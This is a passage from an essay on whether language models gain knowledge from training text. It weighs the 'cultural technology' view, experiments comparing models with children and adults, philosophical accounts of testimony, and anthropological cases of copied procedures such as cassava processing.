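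Farrell and colleagues agree with Sutton that pretraining tests nothing against the world. But Sutton called culture a small thing, while they call the ability to learn from other people's experience arguably the secret of human evolutionary success. Sutton wants to build agents that check things for themselves, whereas Farrell and colleagues expect people and institutions, such as editors and peer review, to do the checking. The literary scholar Ted Underwood describes their view as a somewhat more positive response to language models than dismissing the models as "parrots".

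### Card catalogues and prices

Shalizi (2025) calls language models "a new form of information retrieval" in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. A prompt selects part of the distribution that the model learned in pretraining, and the model samples text that is likely to follow the prompt.

Unlike a card catalogue, a language model can respond to a request that matches nothing in its training text, because it treats different-looking contexts as similar and pools what followed them. For example, it can write a beekeeper's application to run a lighthouse, even if no such letter exists, by drawing on letters from beekeepers, letters to lighthouse authorities and letters from people changing careers. The pooling also determines which differences the model ignores, so it loses some detail.

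Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with that person, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in shared forms. Devising the alphabet took several acts of intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. Shalizi thinks models offer intellect of this kind, made up of the formulas, templates and stereotypes of many traditions.

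The comparison with markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises and people elsewhere buy less coffee, even if they never hear about the frost. The price summarises far more than any buyer knows, but leaves out nearly all the detail. This comparison allows for more novelty than the comparison with a library, since nobody knew the price before people traded. However, a seller who asks too much is left with unsold coffee, whereas a base model isn't penalised for reproducing a common error.

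### Transmission and truth-seeking

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguish two kinds of mental process. Truth-seeking processes, such as perception and causal reasoning, work out the structure of the world from the data it provides, and new evidence can overturn their results. Transmission processes pass a belief or technique faithfully from one person to another, whether or not it fits the world.

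In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), Gopnik illustrates truth-seeking with a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the spoon on the avocado, picks the avocado up and turns it over, and gets hardly any into his mouth. Gopnik regards this as experimenting, and thinks such interventions drive changes in what children and scientists believe.

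Transmitting culture and seeking truth can conflict. Children and adults sometimes copy every step of a procedure, including steps that do nothing. This preserves complicated techniques that the copier doesn't understand, but also preserves mistakes.

Farrell and colleagues write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". Copying saves people the work of finding something out, but someone has to find it out first. Conditions also change. If the ice shifted and every seal hunter only copied, they would all keep using a method that no longer worked. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell adds that the knowledge that survives in a culture need not be good, but is probably somewhat helpful on average, because people got most of it by experimenting.

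Like Silver and Sutton's history of physics, though, this shows only that somebody has to find things out, not that every learner must. So a model's lack of innovation doesn't by itself show that it isn't a learner. A better argument is that people who copy can also check what they copy. Yiu and colleagues cite experiments in which children copied what an adult was trying to do, but not the adult's failed attempts and mistakes.

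Some people who call models cultural technologies deny that discovery and transmission are sharply different. Farrell describes one such theory, by Leif Weatherby, which holds that the most important properties of language do not depend on its relation to the world. On this theory, a model's distance from the world is not a defect. This may help explain how models write fluently, but it doesn't explain why anyone should believe their factual claims, such as what they say Australia's capital is.

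Yiu and colleagues proposed using models to find out which abilities can be acquired through cultural transmission alone, and tried this with two tasks. If a system that has learned only from text can do something, then people could in principle acquire that ability from others. If the system fails, the ability may require contact with the world.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In the first task, participants chose a tool to solve a problem, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options for that problem were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. Tracing the base of the teapot works, while the ruler is associated with compasses but does not help. For comparison, the researchers also asked which object went best with a compass, where the expected answer was the ruler.

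The study included 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The children watched animations, and the models read descriptions. Each model answered every problem six times, with the options in a different order each time.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
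| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing among three objects would give a score of about 33%. text-davinci-003 scored 8.9%, so far below chance that it must have systematically favored the wrong objects, as a system that relied on association would. GPT-4 did much better, but still worse than the children. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), written before they added GPT-4, had described the models as "much less capable" than children and adults.

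Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, object that GPT-4 was 9.3 percentage points behind the children, who were 10.5 points behind the adults, yet nobody took the gap between children and adults as evidence that children can't innovate.

They also wrote 20 new problems, so that models could not have seen the answers, and made them harder by including two misleading objects among four options. People chose correctly 88.2% of the time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 86.0% when told to evaluate each object before choosing, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 scored 46.7% without that instruction. With nine options, people scored 79.1% and GPT-4o scored 71.0%.

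In an earlier experiment with the same problems, GPT-3.5 never chose a wig to sweep the floor, explaining that a wig is not a cleaning tool. GPT-4o always chose it, comparing the hair to the bristles of a broom. Both models did badly when they had to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose, but the models described it as too blunt. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that without handling such objects, it may be hard to know that a ruler can cut a cucumber.

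By Yiu and colleagues' own reasoning, GPT-4o's success suggests that people could learn most of this skill from others. Nobody in either experiment tried out a teapot or a wig, so the task measured what participants already knew about objects, and text contains a great deal of that knowledge. GPT-4o had also learned from images, so its success may not come from text alone. Either way, choosing an unusual tool no longer distinguishes learners that seek truth from those that transmit culture.

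Inventing a tool is harder than choosing one. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of tool discovery by language models, cites evidence that children can use a tool they have seen demonstrated years before they can invent an equivalent. So even young children depend on transmission for much of what they do with tools.

### Finding out what activates a machine

The second task was closer to an experiment on the world. A virtual machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes any single blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Because the machine and the word are new, nobody can recall the answer.

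Yiu and colleagues report that four-year-olds who played freely with the machine worked out which objects were blickets. The researchers then described the children's tests in words to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, which did not find the right rules. Some of these models cited the laboratory's earlier articles as the source of their answers. Systems that used reinforcement learning also struggled. The paper gives no scores for this task.

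*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents reliably found the rule when any one object was enough to light the machine, but failed when several were needed together. Adults tend to make the same mistake. When one object lights the machine by itself, the cause is clear, but when two light it together, the cause could be either one or the combination, so the learner has to test further.

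Gopnik and Yiu also helped test newer models in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026). The study renamed the objects "nexioms" and let adults and models choose their own tests on four objects. Two possible rules and 16 possible sets of nexioms gave 32 hypotheses.

When the machine needed only one nexiom, whichever it was, GPT-5 found both the rule and the objects in all 24 trials, and 48 of 51 adults found both. When the machine needed all of them, GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials (92%), compared with 34 of 51 adults (67%). Its successful trials took about as many tests as the adults' did. The other five models did worse than the adults on this harder rule, succeeding in 1 to 15 of 24 trials. The models faced only six arrangements of objects, four times each, so their exact percentages are less certain than 24 trials would suggest.

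GPT-5 did better than the average adult on the harder rule. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally remained below the best human performers on this rule, but they defined the best performers as people with perfect scores, whom no model could have beaten. GPT-5's result shows that a system that began by predicting text can choose informative tests and learn from the results, at least within a small game. The study did not examine which part of GPT-5's training made this possible.

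The human results support Gopnik's emphasis on acting. On the harder rule, 69% of the adults who did the testing identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% of them identified the objects.

Second-hand evidence was therefore less useful than first-hand evidence. But the watchers received no testimony, so they had to interpret each result themselves. If the tester had told them, "It needs the first and third objects together", they would have had the answer immediately. Writers usually pass on such conclusions along with, or instead of, their raw observations.

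### Whether a library can prove a theorem

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before. A library can't do this, because it holds only the proofs people put in it. Farrell and colleagues' published work suggests several replies, though they weren't responding to these results.

They could say that a new proof recombines old techniques. They expected models to reveal connections across human knowledge that no individual could see, and Yiu and colleagues accept that imitation can produce some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a longer ladder will reach a higher one. But human mathematicians also combine known techniques. If a major theorem counts as recombination, the difference between imitation and innovation no longer separates models from people.

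A stronger reply is that these systems do more than predict text, because they also learn from results. Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not seek truth, and Yiu and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning came closer to doing so than text prediction did. On this reply, the library comparison still fits pretraining but no longer fits many finished systems. The *Science* article's judgement that all such truth-finding systems were very far from human capacities would also be out of date, at least for mathematics.

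They could also answer, as Sutton did, that mathematics is a special case. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) likewise sets aside scientific uses such as protein folding to concentrate on language models as social technologies. The theorems don't show how well models can make discoveries in medicine or politics, where no proof checker can check the results.

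Groups of models can innovate and pass their innovations on to one another. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents developed a language of their own. Only strong models could develop one, but weaker models could learn it from them. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that cumulative culture arose in a simulated society whose agents had lasting memories and could leave artefacts for one another. These results count against the idea that only people can innovate. They are weaker evidence about whether models seek truth, because a new language only has to work for those who use it.

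### Truth and the training objective

Farrell and colleagues argue that models produce false output because they "have no conception of truth and falsity". Yiu and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" because it implies that a model can tell accurate representations from inaccurate ones.

The pretraining loss contains no term for truth, but a system can learn things that its training does not directly reward. Natural selection favours offspring, not true beliefs as such, and people still came to distinguish truth from falsehood. In the toy world described earlier, a model lowered its loss by keeping track of which statements were true. Whether a particular model has some conception of truth therefore depends on what it has learned, and we can't tell that from the objective alone.

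Yiu and colleagues also argue that you can't tell from a probability alone whether a model lacks information or the event is unpredictable. Suppose a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.5 after "The coin came up", and gives the same probability to one of two possible dates for an obscure battle. More reading could settle the date but not the coin toss. This is a sound point about output probabilities, but a model might still represent the difference internally.

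A weaker claim, that pretraining does not reward a model for producing the truth where the writer would have got it wrong, is easier to defend. Yiu and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that nothing in the models' training is designed for truth-seeking. Later training can partly make up for this by rewarding correct answers.

### Leaving the checking to institutions

If models only transmit culture, people need reliable ways to check what the models pass on. Farrell and Shalizi point out that institutions also work with simplified pictures of the world, such as the grain grades used in nineteenth-century Chicago. The grades let buyers trade without inspecting every load, but grain elevator owners could mix good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

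Errors in official summaries can be far more serious. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. Farmers experienced the food shortage directly, but the central authorities relied on the statistics when they took crops, and more than 30 million people starved.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that models could weaken this kind of checking as well as help it. Training for good average performance makes a model better at common cases but worse at rare ones. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner's point that language models are good at grouping public comments on proposed policies when the comments make familiar points, but poor at noticing the unusual comment that contains something new. An agency that read only a model's summaries could miss the one comment explaining why its rule would fail.

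## What makes being told something a source of knowledge

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when people have a right to believe a report they haven't checked. Reductionists say that a hearer needs grounds for trusting the report that don't come from testimony, such as the hearer's own observations. Anti-reductionists say that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. The dispute matters a great deal for a learner that has only text, because it seems to have no grounds of the kind reductionists require.

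### Hume and Reid

Hume gave the classic reductionist account in *Of Miracles* (1748). He held that reason alone cannot discover a connection between any two things. People learn that fire burns wood by seeing it happen, and in his view they trust reports because they have likewise observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses".

Trust should then vary with experience. Hume's grounds for suspicion include witnesses who contradict each other, stand to gain from their story, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. The hearer weighs experience that supports the report against experience that counts against it. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong confidence. The strangeness of an event also makes the report less credible. Hume describes an Indian prince who had never seen the effects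 of frost and refused to believe the first accounts of them. He says the prince "reasoned justly", but the prince was wrong, and a more trusting person would have learned something true.

Thomas Reid gave the opposite account in his *Inquiry*, first published in 1764 and included in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He thought nature gives people two dispositions that fit together. The principle of veracity is a tendency to say what one really thinks. According to Reid, even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people need a motive to lie but not to tell the truth. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what other people say.

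Reid's main evidence is that children trust more than adults do. If people learned to trust through experience, infants would trust nobody and the most experienced adults would trust the most. A child who waited for evidence could never learn from a teacher. Most adults would also lack reasons to believe "the thousandth part" of what they hear. A speaker cannot supply this evidence by promising to be honest, because the hearer would have to trust the promise.

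This is a good argument about how trust begins, but an instinct can mislead people. Hume could accept that children start out trusting and still say that adults need better grounds. The principle of veracity is also not enough for a hearer, because people who say what they believe can be wrong. If 70 of 100 writers believe that Sydney is Australia's capital and say so, all 70 follow the principle and are wrong.

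Reid also gave experience a large role in how adults judge testimony. He wrote that the number of witnesses, their having no stake in the matter and the impossibility of collusion can give testimony far more authority than instinct does. He and Hume therefore disagree more about where trust starts than about how a careful adult should weigh a report.

### Checking an atlas

Coady's objection to Hume is that even careful adults have checked far too little of what they are told. Coady (1994), in *Testimony, Observation and "Autonomous Knowledge"*, credits an early version of this objection to George Campbell, who replied to Hume in 1762. Campbell noticed that "experience" can mean two things. If it means everything humanity has observed, each person knows about nearly all of it from testimony, so Hume's argument is circular. If it means what one person has observed, it supports very little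 of what that person learns from others.

A reader who wants to check an atlas before believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia would find it hard to do so without relying on other testimony. A second atlas is only another report, and its publisher may have copied the first. A geographer could vouch for the atlas, but the reader would have to know who is a real expert, and Coady points out that people learn this from testimony too. The reader could fly to Canberra and see a large building, but would rely on testimony from a sign to identify it as Parliament House, from a guide to learn what happens inside, and from a road sign to know the name of the city.

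The reader has still seen something first-hand, because the building might not have existed. But seeing it confirms the atlas only in combination with what other people say. The same is true of the traveller who looks for the federal parliament in Sydney. Many human checks against the world rely partly on first-hand observation and partly on testimony.

The amount of checking is a separate problem. If the atlas lists 30,000 places and the reader has visited 30 of them, the reader has checked a thousandth of the book. That might be enough if the 30 places were chosen at random, since an atlas with errors in a tenth of its entries would pass all 30 checks only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). But people tend to visit places that are nearby or famous, and mapmakers are most likely to get those right.

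Some philosophers think that Coady's objection misreads Hume. *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* argues that people learn about human nature by observing true reports, and that this knowledge gives them grounds for trusting testimony. A child who hears ten easily checked remarks a day, such as that it is raining or that the milk is finished, will hear more than 36,000 in ten years. That is plenty of evidence that, as Hume says, people remember fairly well, usually prefer the truth and are ashamed to be caught lying. The reply works better for honesty than for competence, because a neighbour's remarks about milk are little evidence of whether cartographers can measure a coastline.

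Coady regards testimony as a basic source of knowledge, much like perception or memory. According to Lipton, Coady argues that a public language could not exist unless testimony were reliable. If people said "rain" as often in dry weather as in wet, no child could learn what the word means. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* replies that Hume's conception of testimony is better than Coady's. Coady's argument is plausible for words like "rain", but it guarantees little about harder subjects, since people can know what "capital" means and still wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia.

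### Default trust and monitoring the speaker

The philosopher Tyler Burge defends a modern version of Reid's position. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, illustrates it with a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane, a city you have never heard of, and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. You have no evidence about whether she is honest. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, you are entitled to believe her because she presented something as true, you understood it and you have no stronger reason not to.

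Burge calls this right an entitlement, and it doesn't depend on having a reason. Perception provides entitlements too. People who see a cup on a table don't first have to prove that their eyes work. On Graham's reading, an entitlement requires that the capacity producing the belief is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions, which are roughly the conditions in which it developed. We judge a heart in a similar way, by how it works in a body. Someone who unknowingly moves to a town full of liars therefore keeps the right to believe what people say there, even if most of it is false.

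Burge also tried to derive the principle from the nature of reason. He argued that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational speaker, and reason generally leads to truth, so what the speaker presents as true is probably true unless something has interfered. Graham grants the principle for the sake of argument but thinks the derivation fails, partly because a perfectly rational person can have an excellent reason to lie. If most people still tell the truth, that may be because of facts about human societies that could have been different.

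Elizabeth Fricker, a British philosopher, holds a position closer to Hume's, called local reductionism. She thinks hearers need grounds to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion, and must monitor the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. If a friend says he has a new puppy, and each time he said this before you visited and saw the pet, you have grounds to believe him that don't depend on anyone else's testimony. Hearers don't have to establish that testimony in general is reliable, partly because reliability varies so much by subject. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends who are probably very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics.

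The main objection to Fricker's requirement is that it is too strict. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to assess a parent's reliability, and a visitor who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger. Fricker exempts children who are still developing, and other reductionists reply that the visitor can use clues from the situation. The psychological evidence on how well adults spot unreliable speakers is mixed.

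Default trust can seem too generous. Lackey imagines that aliens drop a notebook in what looks like English, and that it describes hungry tigers eating some of their friends. You have no evidence against the story, but it seems irrational to believe it, because you don't know whether the aliens use these words as we do, or whether the notebook is a diary, a novel or a language exercise. A person who opens an ordinary book already knows a lot about the kind of people who write books. A base model starts training without that knowledge, although it can later learn the patterns typical of different kinds of text.

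### A teacher who does not believe the lesson

Philosophers have compared testimony to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing water along to put out a fire. It seems that nobody can give others knowledge they lack, just as nobody in the line can pass on water they don't have. Lackey's best-known example challenges this idea. Stella, a schoolteacher, is a devout creationist who rejects evolution, but she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it and considers it her duty to teach what the evidence supports. She prepares a lesson from reliable books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her.

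Stella doesn't know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, on the usual view that knowing something requires believing it. Yet her pupils seem to know it after the lesson. Lackey concludes that to pass on knowledge, a speaker needs to make reliable statements but need not believe or know what they state.

A defender of the bucket brigade can answer that the biologists had the knowledge and Stella passed it on without having it herself. This answer is harder to give in a variation on the case. Suppose Stella finds a fossil on a school trip, works out its age by the methods in her textbook and tells the class the result, which she doesn't believe. If her pupils now know the fossil's age, they know something nobody knew before them. Their knowledge still depends on Stella's contact with the fossil, but not on her believing the result.

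Many writers have no firm opinion about what they write, such as a copywriter who takes the facts in a travel brochure from a reference book. If Lackey is right, readers can still learn from them. Her example of Stella gives less reason to think a learner that may have no beliefs can learn this way, because Stella's pupils believe what she tells them.

The teacher's reliability also depends on how she chose her material. A colleague who taught whatever the school board prescribed might give the same lesson word for word, but the pupils' knowledge would depend on the board's judgement. A reader with only the transcript couldn't tell which teacher had given the lesson.

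### Three sources of reliability

The accounts above differ on whether testimony is reliable because of the original observer's contact with the world, the hearer's own checking, or the practices of the community. Each account has different consequences for a learner that has only text.

On one view, testimony gives knowledge because the original observer had contact with the world, as a surveyor does when measuring where Canberra is or a mother does when present at a birth. Everyone after the observer only has to preserve the result. Hume opens *Of Miracles* with an argument of this kind by the clergyman John Tillotson, who held that the apostles had the evidence of their own senses for Christ's miracles and that this evidence grew weaker as it passed to their disciples. On this view, a text-only learner could acquire knowledge without checking anything, as long as the original observations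 were sound and the text preserved them. But a pupil usually accepts a particular report, whereas pretraining blends the reports of writers who had been to Canberra or looked it up with those of writers who guessed, except where the context lets the model tell them apart.

If the hearer has to do the checking, a text-only learner cannot meet Hume's standard. It can compare reports only with other reports, so it may discover that atlases agree with encyclopedias about Australia and disagree with holiday forums, but not which group is right. Fricker's exemption for young children doesn't obviously help, because children grow out of the stage it covers, and a base model does not unless developers give it tools or train it on the results of its actions. But Hume's standard also rules out a lot of human knowledge, since hardly anyone could show from their own observations that historians are reliable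 about the Middle Ages.

If a community's practices are what make testimony a source of knowledge, people can rely on reports because others catch and punish mistakes. Publishers of bad maps lose customers, and scientists who invent results lose their reputations. Hume's account includes some of this, because in it people feel shame at a lie only if somebody is likely to detect it. He tells the story of Alexander, a false prophet who set himself up in Paphlagonia, where few people were able to expose him. His following eventually included Greek philosophers, and the emperor Marcus Aurelius relied on one of his prophecies for a military expedition. Hume thought the philosophers of Athens would have exposed him at once. Instead, the writer Lucian exposed him after happening to pass through Paphlagonia.

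A community's practices can also be poor guides to the truth. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) summarises the historian Steven Shapin's study of science in seventeenth-century England, where people relied on the word of gentlemen and thought that economic pressures might compromise the honesty of merchants and labourers. This practice may have excluded some liars, but it also excluded many honest witnesses.

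A text-only learner benefits from such practices only where they have affected the text, and its text includes unedited rumours as well as edited encyclopedias. It also cannot take part in the practices as a member of the community can. When a newspaper corrects a story, a subscriber who reads the correction can drop the earlier belief. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict both the story and the correction as passages of text, and it may receive the correction first.

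Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, gives a communal account of this kind. Some members of a community understand why a claim is true, and others can rely on them. Language models "reliably transmit information whose reflective basis has been established in advance", but do not grasp that basis. Hila therefore doesn't think they produce knowledge in the full sense, which requires either understanding the grounds for a claim or consistently evaluating the reliability of its sources. Someone who learned at six that Canberra is Australia's capital, and has never thought about the source since, may not meet this standard either.

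The three accounts can be combined, but the observer's contact with the world seems hardest to do without. If the surveyor guessed Canberra's position and happened to be right, readers don't know where the city is, even if they assessed the publisher carefully and the publisher was honest. Sutton is therefore right to insist on contact with the world. Reductionists and anti-reductionists dispute how much the hearer must add to someone else's contact with it.

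### Whether training text is testimony to a model

All of this assumes that the learner is receiving testimony. An earlier version of *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines testimony as asserting a declarative sentence to a hearer or an audience. Few writers have intended a language model as their audience, so a model trained on their text may not be receiving testimony in this sense.

Under Lackey's definition, testimony need not be addressed to the person or model that learns from it, so overheard remarks and private diaries can count. Her full wording, which Freiman quotes, also counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends to convey the information, however the hearer takes it. An atlas entry meets this condition even if its authors did not expect a model to read it.

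Many philosophers also require that the testifier be a person. Freiman describes a common view on which testifiers must intend to testify, be answerable for what they say, and be capable of being trusted rather than merely relied on. The people who write training text can meet these conditions, but the software that writes an automated weather bulletin cannot. A text can still be informative without being testimony. Fricker, for example, calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that passengers who find out that a machine is speaking still have a good basis for believing them.

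Burge's principle covers only what someone presents as true, which leaves out the plot of a novel and may leave out a quotation. Reid observes in *Judgment* that people can easily tell from the content and context of a remark whether the speaker is testifying or only expressing an opinion. A model often has less context, because a passage from the web may come without the cover, the author's reputation or the tone of voice that would help a person. The training loss is also calculated the same way for a novel, an advertisement and an atlas.

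A model can learn to predict a novel without believing it. To predict a Sherlock Holmes story well, it has to learn that Holmes lives in Baker Street, but it doesn't have to treat him as a real person. More importantly, predicting a sentence is different from accepting it. Someone who hears that a bridge is closed and accepts it will take another road. A model that predicts "The bridge is closed" during pretraining has estimated only that those words are likely to come next.

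Reid distinguished words from natural signs, such as smoke, which is a sign of fire. But a detective can treat words much like natural signs. A suspect's clumsy lie may be a sign of guilt, so the detective can learn from it without believing it. Pretraining uses text more like the detective does, as evidence of what text will follow.

If that is all a base model does, Burge's default right doesn't apply to it, because that is a right to accept what people present as true. The model would have to infer facts from what people write, as the detective infers guilt from the lie. The detective must already know a good deal about people and the world to do this, which is close to what Hume required. So even if anti-reductionists are right about people, it doesn't follow that a model may rely on its training text by default.

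Researchers disagree about whether models accept or believe anything. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model believes a statement if it gives it high confidence compared with the alternatives. But confidence can depend on the wording. In the paper's example, a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but gives "Hamburg" when the sentence is rephrased. The paper therefore also defines a stricter kind of belief, in which the model believes everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. People don't meet that standard either. To meet it, anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them.

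Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The table shows how each applies to a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital.

| Kind of definition | What the model needs besides a correct answer | How a base model might do |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Belief in the strict sense | Fails if rewording the question changes the answer |
| Justified true belief | Belief, and some rationale for it | Depends on what counts as a rationale, such as tracing the answer to its sources |
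| Knowledge as a basic state | The fact is in the model's store of knowledge | Unclear, because researchers had not identified a distinct store |
| Intellectual virtue | A belief that comes only from aiming at the truth | Hard to meet for a system that learned by matching text |
| Predictive success | Probable belief in the fact and its relevant consequences | Testable, for example by asking where the federal parliament meets |

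A base model could pass the last test but fail the one for intellectual virtue. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who disagreed about when a language model can be said to know something. Much of the disagreement seemed to come from different definitions of knowledge.

As Graham explains, Burge thinks that beliefs by their nature have the function of being true. If a model has beliefs, they would have that function whether or not its training aimed at truth, so the crucial question for Burge's account is whether it has any. The model would still need to be reliable in normal conditions. If those are the conditions in which its abilities formed, they include its training text, and the model's right to rely on that text would depend on whether most of what people presented as true in it was true.

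## How far people copy without checking

Sutton told Patel that imitation is a small addition to learning by trial and error. Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist whose account of seal hunting came up in that interview, thinks that people often have to copy procedures they can't explain, and that some would be poisoned if they trusted their own tests instead. His best-known example is cassava.

### Bitter cassava

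Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that people eat throughout the tropics. It contains compounds, mainly linamarin, that can release hydrogen cyanide. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* explains that pounding or crushing the root breaks open its cells and exposes the linamarin to an enzyme that breaks it down. How much poison a cook removes depends on the steps, their order and often the time they take.

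Some varieties contain little of the poison and need only boiling. Bitter varieties contain a lot, which protects them from insects and helps them to grow well in poor soil. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon mainly grow varieties that are high in cyanide, although safer ones are available, according to Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*. Henrich describes how Tukanoan women prepare the roots in a book chapter excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*:

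1. They scrape and grate the roots.
2. They wash the pulp to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid.
3. They boil the liquid to make a drink.
4. They leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days.
5. They bake the fibre and starch.

All this takes the women about a quarter of their day. Henrich imagines a mother who wants to save time. She assumes the steps are meant to remove the bitter taste, so she tries leaving some out and finds that boiling alone removes it. Nobody in her family vomits or has stomach pains, so as far as she can tell, the shorter method works.

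But boiling leaves enough cyanide in bitter cassava to poison people slowly, and her test detects only fast poisoning. Years later, her family may develop goitres, nerve damage or paralysed legs, and she will have little reason to blame a food they have eaten all that time. Her neighbours can't warn her from experience, because their procedure works and they have rarely seen a case of slow poisoning. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that people who follow it can't easily tell what each step does.

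The mother is hypothetical, but in 1981 the physician Hans Rosling investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique that began when people skipped the processing. After a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields. People there knew the processing rule only from others. In a passage that a reader posted beneath Mercier and Morin's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Rosling writes that everyone had always known the roots needed three days of processing, and that nobody had even heard of anyone being poisoned.

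Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, and Olivier Morin, an anthropologist, doubt that cassava processing is an example of blind copying. The early, laborious steps have the obvious benefits of removing the bitterness and preventing immediate sickness. Only the two days of standing seem pointless, and they take little effort. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, whose field research Henrich relies on, whether this step changed the taste. She replied that it gave the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that people preferred. People often commented on how well a woman made her bread.

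This is a good objection to the claim that the cooks have no reason for what they do. But Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may like the taste because they grew up with it, and suggest giving people from other cultures both kinds of bread to see which they prefer. Even if everyone preferred the sour bread, the cooks would be testing its flavour and not its safety. They would avoid slow poisoning only because the method that makes tastier bread also happens to remove more cyanide.

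Cooks could have preserved the procedure without testing it for slow poisoning. Henrich proposes that people tend to copy those who are healthy and successful, so safer methods spread over generations even if nobody knows why they are safer. This is an inference from how well the procedure works, since nobody recorded how it developed.

### Fish that pregnant women avoid

Fiji provides better evidence about how people learn such rules. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) describes a study of three villages on Yasawa Island, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some large fish accumulate ciguatera toxins. These cause diarrhoea and tingling or numbness, and can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. Villagers can't detect the toxins, and most fish of the dangerous species carry too little to make anyone ill.

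More than 87% of the women interviewed said that pregnant women must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, the toxic species on the researchers' list. Fewer than 5% said this of staples such as yams and cassava. The researchers then asked 75 women, who had been pregnant a total of 269 times, when they had suffered fish poisoning.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Fish poisonings per 100 women per year |
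|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 |
| Pregnant | 4.3 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 |

The last 28 weeks of pregnancy are the better test of the taboos, because many women feel sick in early pregnancy and avoid all fish. The rate was about 30% below normal in the last 28 weeks and about 60% below normal during breastfeeding.

A woman could hardly discover this benefit for herself. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. Even if the taboos caused the whole reduction, they would have prevented

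2.7 × (0.070 − 0.043) + 4.7 × (0.070 − 0.027) ≈ 0.28

poisonings per woman, or about one for every three or four women over all those years. To notice the effect, someone would have to compare many women's histories, as the researchers did.

The women's accounts fit this. When the researchers asked how they had learned the taboos, fewer than 5% mentioned direct experience, and all of those had also learned from other people. Most named their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or wise women, whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. In two of the villages, 60 people named the same wise woman. Villagers were more likely to name women who were older and knew more about medicinal plants, so they were judging whom to learn from even though they couldn't check the taboos themselves.

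A minority of women also avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic but which villagers see as similar to moray eels. These women agreed less with the majority about other foods (87% agreement, compared with 93%). Henrich and Henrich suspect that they had received less clear instruction and had extended the rule by analogy.

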